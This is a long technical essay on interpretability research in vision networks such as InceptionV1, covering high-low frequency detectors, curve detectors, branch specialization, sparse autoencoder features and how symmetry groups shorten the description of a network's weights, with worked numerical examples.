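The photographs that activate neuron 136 most strongly often show a sharp, textured object, such as the lattice of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. But the neuron also fires where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark. A watermark isn't the boundary of an object, so the researchers distinguish these neurons from boundary detectors. These photographs all come from the top of the activation range, so sampling across the whole range, as Gorton does, would be a useful check.

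To measure tuning curves, the researchers drew synthetic images with a fine pattern in one half and a coarse pattern in the other. They rotated the images and varied the ratio between the two frequencies so that the result would not depend on one arbitrary choice of textures. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full 360 degrees, as detectors of dark-to-bright edges do.

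### Two ingredients in different arrangements

These neurons could get their orientation in two ways. The previous layer might already contain small detectors of a change in texture, each with its own angle, which mixed3a would only need to refine, just as late curve detectors develop from early ones. Or the previous layer might contain only neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture at any angle, and the orientation would then have to come from where mixed3a places them in its window.

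In neuron 110, most of the strong weights from conv2d2 are either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. This supports the idea that the neuron's response depends on where high and low frequencies appear. Schubert and colleagues found that all the high-low frequency detectors are built from the same two clusters of conv2d2 neurons. One cluster appears to respond to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones. The detectors differ only in the spatial pattern of their weights.

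To confirm the clusters, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a large table of numbers by a few recurring patterns. Suppose that a detector has the following weights from four neurons in the previous layer:

| Position | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Right | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

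Neuron A always has twice the weight of B, and C always has twice the weight of D, so we can combine the four neurons into two factors, 0.8A + 0.4B and 0.6C + 0.3D. The detector adds the first factor on the left and subtracts it on the right, and does the opposite with the second.

For the real weights, let w_d(p, c) be the weight that detector d gives to neuron c at position p. The factorization is

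w_d(p, c) ≈ s_d(p) h(c) + t_d(p) l(c),

where h and l are lists of neurons that all the detectors share, and s_d and t_d are the spatial patterns of one detector. The version in the paper is one-sided: it allows negative numbers in the spatial patterns but not in h and l. Each factor is therefore a group of neurons that act together, and the spatial pattern determines where the group excites the detector and where it inhibits it.

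The researchers then tested the factors separately from the detectors. They visualized each one and got a generic fine texture for h and a generic coarse texture for l. They also generated images with a single texture, varying its frequency and its angle. Both factors mostly disregarded the angle. After averaging over angles, the h factor responded to high frequencies and the l factor to low ones, for wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. (The test textures were made of cosine waves at right angles to each other, so turning them changed them slightly, and some of the remaining dependence on angle may come from the images.)

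This factorization shortens the description of the fifteen detectors from 25,920 weights to 654 numbers. Each detector has a 3×3 window onto the 192 neurons of conv2d2, so it has 1,728 weights. The two factors, which all the detectors share, need 384 numbers, and each detector needs another 18 for its spatial patterns. Schubert and colleagues do not say how closely such a reconstruction matches the original weights.

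The two factors could perhaps be reduced to one. In the example above, the spatial pattern for neurons C and D is the exact negative of the pattern for A and B. If we allowed negative numbers in the lists of neurons, a single factor, 0.8A + 0.4B − 0.6C − 0.3D, would be enough. The real spatial patterns are also very nearly negatives of each other. To a good approximation, then, the detectors use one quantity, how much more fine texture than coarse texture there is at each position, and the non-negativity rule splits it into two factors. The spatial pattern also appears to rotate from one detector to the next, which Olah and colleagues treat as the simplest case of a general symmetry in the weights.

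### A worked example

An ordinary edge filter can't detect a change in texture. Take a row of pixels with a fine texture on the left and a coarse one on the right, where +1 is bright and −1 is dark:

```
+1 -1 +1 -1 +1 -1 +1 -1  |  +1 +1 +1 +1 -1 -1 -1 -1
```

Both halves have an average brightness of zero, so a filter that subtracts one half's brightness from the other's gives zero. The network has to measure the texture on each side before comparing the two.

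A small filter with weights −¼, ½, −¼ measures fine texture. On the left half, its output alternates between +1 and −1, which still averages to zero. To avoid this cancellation, the network can also apply the opposite filter, pass both outputs through a ReLU and add the results, as it does with Gabor filters in conv2d1. The sum, which we will call H, is then 1 at every position on the left half. On the coarse texture, continued indefinitely in both directions, H repeats the pattern 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, which averages 0.25.

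A filter that averages two neighbouring pixels, together with its opposite, gives a measure of coarse texture, L. This measure is zero everywhere on the fine texture because each bright pixel cancels a dark one. On the coarse texture, its values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75.

A detector of fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right can now add up the evidence from the two sides:

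(H − L on the left) + (L − H on the right).

For the row above, this is (1 − 0) + (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.5. If we swap the two textures, it is (0.25 − 0.75) + (0 − 1) = −1.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. A uniform texture gives zero because the two sides cancel. The detector for the opposite arrangement has the same weights with their signs reversed:

| Left side | Right side | Fine-left detector | Fine-right detector | Sum of the two |
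|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | coarse | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| coarse | fine | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| fine | fine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coarse | coarse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fine | blank | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| coarse | blank | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row contains a small error, because the fine-right detector fires even though there is no fine detail on the right. A bias of −0.5 would remove the error and reduce the correct response from 1.5 to 1.

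If we write F for H − L, the detector computes F on the left minus F on the right. An edge filter does the same thing, but with a map of brightness instead of texture. The real weights partly fit this description. Schubert and colleagues notice that each column of weights roughly follows the pattern 1, 2, 1, as in the Sobel filter, a standard edge filter that gives the middle row twice the weight of the others. A detector for a change in texture across a horizontal boundary can use the same measurements, placed one above the other.

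### Where the account is approximate

In InceptionV1, signals from conv2d2 pass through a 1×1 convolution and a ReLU before they reach the 3×3 convolution in mixed3a. For the factorization, the researchers ignored the ReLU and multiplied the weights of the two convolutions together. They also traced the detectors back one layer further, to conv2d1, by removing all the ReLUs in between, and found a fine and a coarse factor there as well. They call this kind of linearization "not a great approximation" of how the network behaves, but useful for a rough idea of which neurons influence which.

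In the worked example, the alternating +1 and −1 of the fine texture would cancel without a ReLU, and the detector would have nothing to measure. If we removed every ReLU from the pixels onwards, each neuron in mixed3a would reduce to one large linear filter, which can't distinguish textures of equal average brightness. But the complex Gabors in conv2d1 have already added up rectified outputs, so removing only the later ReLUs should do less damage. This could be tested directly by rebuilding the detectors' weights from the two factors, running the network with all its ReLUs in place and comparing the responses with the original ones, but the paper does not include such a test.

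Another problem is that the 1×1 convolution may be part of the reason the factors come out so cleanly, as Schubert and colleagues acknowledge. It is a bottleneck that reduces conv2d2 to fewer channels, which the 3×3 convolution then arranges in space. This structure already resembles the factorization, with lists of neurons on one side and spatial patterns on the other. A bottleneck limits how many combinations of neurons are available, but it would not by itself make one combination respond to fine texture and another to coarse. More convincingly, the researchers found similar factors in networks without this bottleneck.

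One neuron in conv2d2, neuron 181, doesn't fit this account neatly. It detects texture contrast itself, so it already has the kind of spatial structure that the previous layer supposedly lacks. If the detector mixed3a 70 used that structure, its weights from neuron 181 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, along the expected boundary. Instead they follow the pattern of the fine-texture factor, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The researchers suggest that neuron 181 may simply respond more strongly to high frequencies, which would explain most of the weights but not the bias. Measuring the neuron's tuning curve on uniform textures could test this explanation.

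So the exception barely weakens the claim that orientation comes from placement. But it shows that the factorization can put a neuron in the fine-texture group without describing everything the neuron responds to.

### From texture changes to object boundaries

The next layer, mixed3b, contains object boundary detectors. They combine several signs that one object ends and another begins, including edges and changes in colour. A change in texture is another sign, useful where the two surfaces are equally bright.

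Which side has the finer texture doesn't matter for detecting a boundary. Neuron 345 in mixed3b, which detects vertical boundaries, has strong positive weights from high-low frequency detectors of both polarities, arranged along a vertical line. The weights for the two polarities are very similar, as they are in the other boundary detectors that Schubert and colleagues examined. The last column of the table adds such a pair, and fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine boundaries both give 1.5. The sum has only 180 degrees of distinct orientations, while the high-low frequency detectors have 360. Complex Gabors discard the polarity of an edge in the same way.

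Negative weights also help neuron 314 detect a double boundary. High-low frequency detectors excite it where a boundary should run at a particular angle and inhibit it where the surface should continue without interruption.

To find out how common these uses are, the researchers ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors. Of the top 20, eight take part in some form of boundary detection. The detectors also feed neurons for bumps and divots, for lines and curves, and for an hourglass shape, as well as a neuron that compares the texture in the centre of its window with the texture around it. Schubert and colleagues call boundary detection by far the main use. It is an important use, but the other twelve neurons in the top 20 do something else. The ranking also doesn't account for how often each detector fires, and a large weight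 has little effect if its detector seldom does. Switching off the fifteen detectors and measuring how much the boundary neurons' responses weaken would give stronger evidence.

### The same detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues also found individual high-low frequency detector neurons in three other classifiers. A layer's depth here means its index divided by the number of layers.

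| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Each network has its own set of preferred angles, which covers the full 360 degrees. The detectors appear at strikingly similar relative depths across the networks, but these depths are not very precise. AlexNet has only eight layers with weights, so moving its detectors by one layer would change their relative depth by more than ten percentage points.

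The detectors also seem to be built the same way across networks. The researchers factorized the detectors' incoming weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3, a relative of InceptionV4. In all three, they found a fine and a coarse factor with nearly opposite spatial patterns. This is better evidence than the detectors' similar responses alone, because different circuits could produce similar responses.

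All these networks are convolutional and were trained on photographs, so the result may be due as much to these similarities as to the feature's usefulness. Photographers often keep the subject in focus and let the background blur, so a change in texture is a good clue to where the subject ends. In a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of scenes rather than objects, the researchers found only approximate candidates for the detectors, in three directions. They expect most practical datasets to produce the detectors, but suppose that one could design an artificial dataset that doesn't.

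### A possible counterpart in mice

The closest biological parallel so far is in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026). They recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice viewing 5,100 photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They then used this model to generate twenty images for each neuron, essentially by feature visualization with a diversity term. The images were as different from one another as possible, but each had to produce at least 85 percent of the neuron's highest predicted response.

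The researchers then showed the images to the same mice. On average, the neurons responded at 75 percent of the level for their single best image, somewhat below the prediction. For many neurons, one part of the image contained a texture that could shift without much loss of response, and a separate part contained a pattern that had to stay fixed. Blanking out the texture reduced the response to 33 percent of its level for the best image, and blanking out the fixed pattern reduced it to 74 percent.

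In about 77 percent of the neurons, the shifting texture had a higher median frequency than the fixed pattern. To test whether the neurons respond to frequency boundaries, Ding and colleagues took photographs of birds with each bird's outline marked, then filled the bird and the background with gratings. For 99 percent of the neurons, the most effective crop of these images contained a boundary. The two sides of that crop differed only in frequency for 39 percent of all neurons, only in orientation for 22 percent, and in both for 38 percent. By contrast, most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single uniform grating.

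The researchers ran the grating test only on the predictive model. Convolutional networks often develop detectors for changes in frequency, so some of this preference might come from the model itself. The difference from the simulated cells makes this less likely, but recording real neurons as they view the gratings would settle it. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, nevertheless says in a University of Göttingen statement that the two-part neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, information needed to separate an object from its background.

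In their discussion, Ding and colleagues note the parallel with high-low frequency detectors and suggest that animals and networks may share this way of detecting boundaries. Their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), went further, calling the resemblance "striking" and suggesting in its abstract that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract no longer mentions artificial networks. The more cautious wording suits the evidence, because the comparison is based on published descriptions of the network's neurons rather than on showing both systems the same images.

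The coarse side of a high-low frequency detector should respond to almost any coarse texture, because the factor behind it responds to low frequencies in general, whereas the coarse side of a typical two-part mouse neuron responds only to a particular pattern in a particular place. When the researchers tried a description closer to the network's detectors, in which both parts could shift, the resulting images were less effective and less like the originals.

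## Are curve detectors rotated copies of one feature?

Mixed3b contains curve detectors as well as object boundary detectors. Gorton considers the curve detectors probably the best-characterised neurons in InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and curved edges at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels according to Olah and colleagues. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a long study of ten of these neurons.

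For the ten neurons to be rotated copies of one feature, each must detect curves rather than something that often accompanies them, such as edges or round objects. The ten must also respond alike apart from the angle.

### Photographs sorted by activation

Much of the work with photographs covers only neuron 379, because it involved labelling images by hand. Before the ReLU, the neuron's value averages about −200 and is positive in only 11 percent of cases. Strong responses are rarer still, and their frequency falls exponentially as the response grows.

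The researchers drew images at random from each range of activation. The strongest activations came from curves much like the neuron's feature visualization. Weak positive activations came from curves that were too flat, slightly off angle or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero mostly came from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off the preferred angle. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off. The ReLU therefore cuts off the tuning curve at roughly 45 degrees on either side, so the neuron responds to about a quarter of all orientations.

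Without seeing the activations, Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images into four groups: curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and images with no curve. The groups separated clearly by activation, but many of the images that activated the neuron were in the group with no curve.

To find out why, the researchers multiplied the activity of each mixed3a neuron by its weight to neuron 379, and generated an image from the result. This showed faint curves in many of the photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having none. It also gave evidence that the neuron isn't a clock detector, even though many of its strongest examples are clocks, because the contributions came from the curves in the picture. The method is biased because it draws its images using the features of mixed3a, which include curve detectors. It is therefore better evidence of which earlier neurons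 caused a response than of what a person would see in the photograph.

When neuron 379 fires strongly, the image almost always contains a curve, but it is much less certain that an image with a curve will make the neuron fire strongly. Strong firing is so rare that most images labelled as curves fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, so they give no figure for the share of curves the neuron detects.

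The researchers prefer to weight each response by its strength. If a neuron fires at strength 50 in 100 places and at strength 1,000 in five, the strong responses make up less than 5 percent of the cases but half of the total activation that the next layer receives. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of neuron 379's output. The researchers suspect that labelling errors and noisy images explain the other 45 percent. The faint curves make this plausible, but it has not been confirmed.

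### Rotating and bending the curve

The researchers took photographs that activate one curve detector, rotated them, and recorded how all the curve detectors responded. Each neuron's response forms a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred angle, and as one neuron stops firing, the next one starts. This pattern is hard to explain if the neurons detect particular objects. Rotating a clock might stop a detector of upright clocks from firing, but we would not expect a neighbouring curve detector to start firing as a result.

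In a simple model of how the activity moves, ten detectors have preferred angles 36 degrees apart. Each responds with cos 2Δ to a curve Δ degrees from its preferred angle, and with zero beyond 45 degrees. The real detectors' tuning curves have a different shape but a similar cut-off.

| Angle of the curve | Detector at 0° | Detector at 36° | Detector at 72° | Detector at 108° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
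| 36° | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 54° | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |

Rotating a curve by 36 degrees shifts the pattern of activations by one detector, as equivariance requires. Two or three detectors are active at any angle, so a later layer could use their relative strengths to tell apart curves that differ by less than 36 degrees.

Photographs aren't labelled with the radius of their curves, so the researchers also drew curves of known angle and radius. Some of these drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. The neurons responded similarly when the researchers changed the colours or filled in the shapes. Since the drawings contain no clocks, plates or wheels, these responses are the clearest evidence that the neurons don't detect particular objects.

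Tight curves activate a neuron over a wider range of angles than flat ones, so the region where it fires is a triangle on a plot of response against angle and curvature. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians, so an arc 90 pixels long turns through 86 degrees at a radius of 60 pixels and 43 degrees at a radius of 120. A tight curve can therefore contain a stretch at the neuron's preferred angle even if most of the curve is at other angles.

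The triangle also has ragged edges, where barely visible changes in the drawing shift the response by several standard deviations. The researchers see the same sensitivity as early as the Gabor family in conv2d1. This limits how literally we can take the word "copy", because two neurons can have matching bumps on average and still respond differently to small changes.

### Edges and corners

A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the curve detectors respond partially to edges in a narrow range of orientations. Perhaps they respond to any shape that has an edge in that range.

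To test this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines and varied their orientation. The responses formed two bands. In each band, one arm of the corner lined up with a tangent of the preferred curve. The response was strongest where the bands met, at the corner that most resembled the curve. The researchers then rounded the corner in steps. With each step, the strongest response grew and the space between the two bands filled in.

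A detector of single edges would not be expected to respond more as the corner became rounder. The partial response to corners also fits a curve detector that adds up evidence along the curve. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) suggests something similar for AlexNet in its breakdown of a detector of concentric circles. A corner matches an arc's direction at the arc's two ends, which may be enough to partially activate an arc detector.

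Curve detectors respond slightly more strongly to a curve when short lines stick out from it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing and consider several explanations without choosing one. The preference might exist because spokes and clock markings make the pattern common in photographs, because it helps to detect fur, or as a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. Line detectors show combing too, which fits a side effect better than a special use for wheels and clocks. If every curve detector has the same preference, they can still be rotated copies of one template that includes it.

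### How the network builds a curve

Test images cannot rule out a rare trigger that none of them contains. The weights provide a separate check, because a second trigger would need its own connections.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) trace these connections in *Curve Circuits*. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Gabor filters feed "proto-lines", which feed lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors of mixed3b. At each step, a detector has positive weights from simpler shapes along its tangent, so it responds to short pieces that point in the curve's direction at each point.

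This is clearest in the last step, where each curve detector has a 5×5 grid of weights for every neuron in mixed3a. Olah and colleagues find that the weights from an early curve detector of the same orientation are strongly positive along the curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The weights from an early detector of the opposite orientation are negative along the curve.

Neighbouring positions on this grid are 8 pixels apart, so the window spans 32 pixels from the first centre to the last. Over that distance, a curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns by about 31 degrees. Olah and colleagues report that when an early detector's angle differs slightly from that of the later one, its positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better. The curve's turn across the window may explain this pattern.

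The negative weights may also explain why the later detectors are cleaner. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, curve detectors respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues call these responses echoes, and find none in mixed3b. Take four early detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and suppose that a curve at 0 degrees gives

(1, 0, 0.3, 0),

where 0.3 is the echo. Let each later detector give a weight of 1 to the early detector at its own angle, −0.25 to those a quarter turn away and −0.5 to the opposite one. The later detector at 0 degrees then receives 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The one at 180 degrees receives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and the other two receive −0.325 each. After the ReLU, the result is

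(0.85, 0, 0, 0).

Without the negative weights, the echo would have passed through at 0.3. I made up the numbers, but their signs match those of the weights Olah and colleagues show for four curve detectors 90 degrees apart.

 

In this example, the weight between two detectors depends only on the angle between them. If the curve makes a quarter turn, the early response becomes (0, 1, 0, 0.3) and the later one (0, 0.85, 0, 0), so the later family inherits the equivariance of the earlier one. In the real network, each of these weights is a 5×5 grid that has to turn as well. A curve detector at 90 degrees uses early detectors whose orientations and positions are both turned by 90 degrees. For the high-low frequency detectors, only the positions had to turn, because the fine and coarse texture factors have no preferred angle.

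Olah and colleagues picked these four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, so the rest of the family is probably less tidy. As with the high-low frequency detectors, the grids come from multiplying two convolutions together and ignoring the ReLU between them. Many smaller weights also remain unexplained. Olah and colleagues see no sign of a second trigger among them, so a strong one is unlikely, but a weak or rare one is still possible.

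### A circuit written by hand

If this account of the circuit is right, it should be possible to build curve detectors from it. One of the researchers did so, choosing the weights by hand without looking at the originals. According to Shah, the circuit has around 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* tests the handwritten neurons and the original ones on drawn curves and finds that they respond in roughly the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

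This test rules out the possibility that the researchers' explanation of the weights was merely appealing. If the explanation had left out an essential step, a circuit built from it would not detect curves. The result shows that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but InceptionV1 may also use other mechanisms, since different circuits can produce similar responses.

Shah also notes that the hand-written version lacks the original's robustness to colours and textures, so the template captures the geometry of a curve better than it handles the variety of photographs. Some of the small, unexplained weights may provide this robustness. If so, a description that discards them as noise would omit something the network needs.

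A vision transformer can also build curves from lines. It divides the image into patches and exchanges information between them, whereas a convolutional network slides filters across the image. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a detector of upper-half curves in one vision transformer. Line detectors combine into a simple curve detector, which combines with more line detectors into a more complex one. The paper calls this circuit mechanistically similar to those of InceptionV1. This is only one example, but it suggests that building curves from lines doesn't depend on convolution.

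### The missing angles

The weakest part of the rotated-copies account is the spacing of the detectors. When Cammarata and colleagues plotted the tuning curves of mixed3b's curve detectors around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. In the model with ten detectors, removing the one at 36 degrees would reduce the strongest response to a curve at that angle from 1 to 0.31.

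Uneven spacing also weakens the group description. Ten evenly spaced detectors form an orbit of the group of ten rotations, so the template and the group specify them all. If the spacing is uneven, a rotation of 36 degrees no longer turns every detector into another member of the family. We can still produce each neuron by rotating the template, but we have to list each angle.

Part of the explanation is that mixed3b also has "double curve" detectors, which respond to curves at two quite different angles and help fill the gaps. Superposition would predict such neurons, with a different combination of neurons representing each missing angle.

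Gorton tested this idea with an SAE that learned a dictionary of 768 directions from the 96 neurons of the 5×5 branch. A popular PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 had small errors in a normalization layer that changed its behaviour significantly, so Gorton corrected them to make the comparison with the earlier study fair. Gorton then repeated the earlier test with drawn curves. Some SAE features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles where no single neuron did.

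The SAE represented neuron 359, a double curve detector, mainly with three features: a curve facing left, a curve facing right, and another double curve. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew.

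The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose that a left curve activates neuron 359 and a second neuron, while a right curve activates neuron 359 and a third. As in the earlier toy case with four neurons, the penalty is lower when each curve has its own direction than when each is a sum of two, a double-curve feature for neuron 359 and a feature for the other neuron. A larger λ increases the added penalty for keeping the double-curve feature.

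By the same reasoning, the trend is not conclusive, because the penalty favours a single direction for any group of neurons that regularly fire together, whether or not later layers use that combination as one feature. The result supports Gorton's suspicion, but the weights into mixed4a would be stronger evidence. If some neurons there depend on the left curve but not the right one, the network itself must be separating the two.

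Gorton shows a selection of the new curve features and reports that they fill several gaps, but does not measure how completely the features cover the circle. A later paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), finds that SAE features fill most of the gaps, although it argues that a single learned block represents the whole family better. The gaps between neurons therefore seem to result mostly from how we examine the layer. The description "rotated copies of one feature" fits the features of mixed3b better than its neurons.

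### Why the curves share a branch

Earlier work supports Gorton's decision to study only the 5×5 branch. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) lists 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including detectors for double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 are in the 5×5 branch, which has only a fifth of the layer's neurons. If each neuron had an independent one-in-five chance of being in that branch, the probability that all 30 would be there is 0.2³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹.

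That rules out chance, but the main alternative explanation is filter size. The 5×5 branch has the largest filters in the layer, and a large filter is useful for following a curve. Voss and colleagues acknowledge this confound and offer a counterexample. The 5×5 branch of the previous layer, mixed3a, contains no curve detectors, even though that layer works at the same scale and has fairly similar features. That branch specializes in colour and holds all nine of the layer's detectors of black-and-white versus colour.

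They hypothesize that a feedback loop during training makes a branch specialize. Each of these branches has two stages, with a 1×1 convolution feeding a larger one. Once the second stage begins to form curve detectors, training favors first-stage features that help build them, and those features make further curve-related features easier to learn. This could explain why a branch specializes, but not why it specializes in curves.

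The earliest known case comes from AlexNet, whose designers split its first layers into two branches to train it on two graphics processors. One branch learned black-and-white Gabor filters and the other learned colour detectors. Voss and colleagues report that the same split appears when they retrain AlexNet, and when they train it on scenes instead of objects. They also found that in a version of InceptionV1, whose first two layers have no branches, the strongest pattern in the size of the weights between those layers separated colour from black and white. Branches may therefore reveal a division that networks tend to develop anyway.

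*Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) describes earlier observations of this kind as "qualitative by nature". The count for mixed3b is quantitative, but it depends on people's judgments about which neurons are related to curves, and it treats each neuron as one feature.

SAEs avoid the second problem. In Gorton's later run on all of mixed3b, no feature lay entirely within the 5×5 branch, but the features most concentrated there still tended to be curve detectors. So the branch specializes in curves only partly, and the SAE trained on that branch alone captured only part of each curve feature. Gorton argues that the features this SAE found remain valid, though others may be hidden because they are spread over several branches.

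*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, by Matthew Bozoukov, extends the question to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. It uses an SAE that keeps only the 32 strongest features for each activation vector, so it needs no sparsity penalty. In mixed4a, the 5×5 branch's features seem to be complex shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suggested. In mixed4b and mixed4c, many respond to animals in certain positions or facing a certain way, and in mixed4d and mixed4e, many respond to particular species. Colour features rely more on a 1×1 branch.

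These later specializations are weaker than the one for curves. In mixed4d, animal-part features have 40 to 60 percent of their weight in the 5×5 branch, and *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* counts a feature in mixed4c as specialized at around 40 percent. The study gives examples rather than a full classification and does not return to mixed3b, so Gorton's run on the whole layer is still more direct evidence of where the curve features are.

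## How much shorter does a symmetry group make the description of a network?

If the ten curve detectors in mixed3b were exact copies at evenly spaced rotations, one template and ten rotations would describe them all. Their input weights would repeat too, because a detector rotated by 36 degrees needs the same inputs, also rotated by 36 degrees. A symmetry group can therefore shorten both the list of features and the much longer list of weights.

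### Counting the members of a family

A complete family is the orbit of its template, so its number of members is the size of the group divided by the size of the stabilizer, the set of transformations that leave the template unchanged. Two transformations g and h give the same member exactly when applying g and then undoing h leaves the template unchanged, so the group splits into batches the size of the stabilizer, and each batch gives a different member.

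*Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (2020) relies on the same matching of members to batches in its theory of networks with built-in symmetry.

For example, a group that acts on both angle and colour might have eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, and twelve hue shifts, 30 degrees apart on the colour wheel. Any rotation can combine with any hue shift, so the group has 96 transformations.

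| Feature | Transformations that change nothing | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of any colour | 12 (all hue shifts) | 8 |
| Line of any colour | 24 (all hue shifts, with or without a half turn) | 4 |
| One hue in the centre, the opposite hue around it | 8 (all rotations) | 12 |
| One hue on one side, the opposite hue on the other | 2 | 48 |

The last row is the least obvious. A colour-contrast detector might have green on the left and purple on the right. Shifting every hue by 180 degrees swaps the two colours, and a half turn swaps them back. Either change alone gives a different detector, but the two together give the original. The stabilizer therefore has two members, so the 96 combinations give only 48 distinct detectors.

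Olah and colleagues write this symmetry as (hue + 180, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180). Their chart of colour-contrast neurons covers all 360 degrees of orientation but only 180 degrees of hue. Moving past the bottom of the chart leads back to the top, with orientation shifted by 180 degrees.

A half turn and a 180-degree hue shift together leave a first-layer filter unchanged if its weights at position p have the form s(p)·c. Here s is a spatial pattern that is positive on one side and equally negative on the other, and c is a list of three colour weights that sum to zero, such as −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue. The half turn changes s into −s and the hue shift changes c into −c, so the two minus signs cancel. If the colour weights did not sum to zero, the filter would also respond to brightness, which a hue shift does not change, and the symmetry would fail.

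The count of 48 is a maximum. The first layer of InceptionV1 has only 64 neurons, so a complete colour-contrast family at this spacing would leave little room for other features. A trained layer can instead hold a scattered sample of the family, and we then have to specify which members it contains.

### Why the weights repeat

Take a layer of neurons a that feeds a later layer of neurons b. Before its bias and ReLU, the later neuron b receives

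y(b) = Σ W(a→b) x(a),

where x(a) is the activity of the earlier neuron a, and the sum runs over all the earlier neurons. For the moment, we count a neuron at each position separately, so W(a→b) is a single number.

Now transform the image with T. If the earlier layer is equivariant, the activity of a passes to another neuron, which we can call Ta. The new activity of Ta is the old activity of a, so the later neuron Tb receives

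y′(Tb) = Σ W(Ta→Tb) x(a).

For the later layer to be equivariant too, this has to equal y(b). The two sums agree for every pattern of activity if

W(a→b) = W(Ta→Tb).

They agree only under this condition, because when a single earlier neuron is active, each sum has only one term. The weight between two neurons can therefore depend only on how they are related, such as the angle between them. The biases must also match across each family.

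Olah and colleagues point out that ordinary convolution follows this rule, with shifts as the transformations. Convolution already makes by far the largest reduction. On the 28 by 28 grid of mixed3b, it replaces 784 copies of each set of weights with one, ignoring the borders. Sharing weights across ten rotations would shorten the description by at most another factor of ten.

Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017) prove a general version in *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*. They draw a layer as lines from inputs to outputs and give two lines the same colour if they share a weight. If different colours have different weights, the layer is equivariant to exactly those rearrangements of inputs and outputs that preserve the colours. We can therefore find how many weights a symmetric layer needs by counting orbits again, this time orbits of pairs of neurons. *On the Equivariant Learning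 of the $Q$-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) states the same rule for cyclic groups, with one free parameter for each orbit.

A trained network can behave equivariantly even if its weights don't repeat exactly, because it only has to handle the patterns of activity that photographs produce. If two earlier neurons always fire in the same proportion, some of the weight could move from one to the other without changing the output. The proof by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also assumes that the nonlinearity always rises, whereas a ReLU is flat below zero. A ReLU neuron with zero bias, non-negative inputs and only negative weights never fires, whatever the exact weights are. So matching tuning curves don't establish that the weights repeat, and researchers have to inspect the weights as well.

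### Three kinds of circuit

In a convolutional network, each pair of neurons has a small grid of weights, or kernel. A rotation moves positions in the image as well as passing activity between neurons, so the kernel from Ta to Tb is the kernel from a to b, turned. How much this saves depends on which of the two neurons belongs to a rotated family. For families of ten, the counts are these:

| Circuit | Kernels in use | Kernels to store |
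|---|---|---|
| Invariant → equivariant | 10 | 1 |
| Equivariant → invariant | 10 | 1 |
| Equivariant → equivariant | 100 | 10 |

The circuit of the high-low frequency detectors is invariant→equivariant, because only the positions turn. Olah and colleagues find the same arrangement in detectors for colour on one side and black and white on the other, which take their inputs from a general colour factor and a black-and-white factor. The network then combines these detectors into neurons that respond to black and white in the centre with colour around it, or the reverse. It thus creates an orientation in one step and partly discards it in the next.

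That later step is an equivariant→invariant circuit. Olah and colleagues' main example builds centre-surround neurons from green–purple contrast detectors, and its weights form the same pattern as those of the high-low frequency detectors with inputs and outputs swapped. To see how it works, take four contrast detectors, which respond to green on the right, at the top, on the left and at the bottom, with purple on the other side. A neuron for a green centre could have this kernel from the detector of green on the right:

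```
0  0  0
1  0 -1
0  0  0
```

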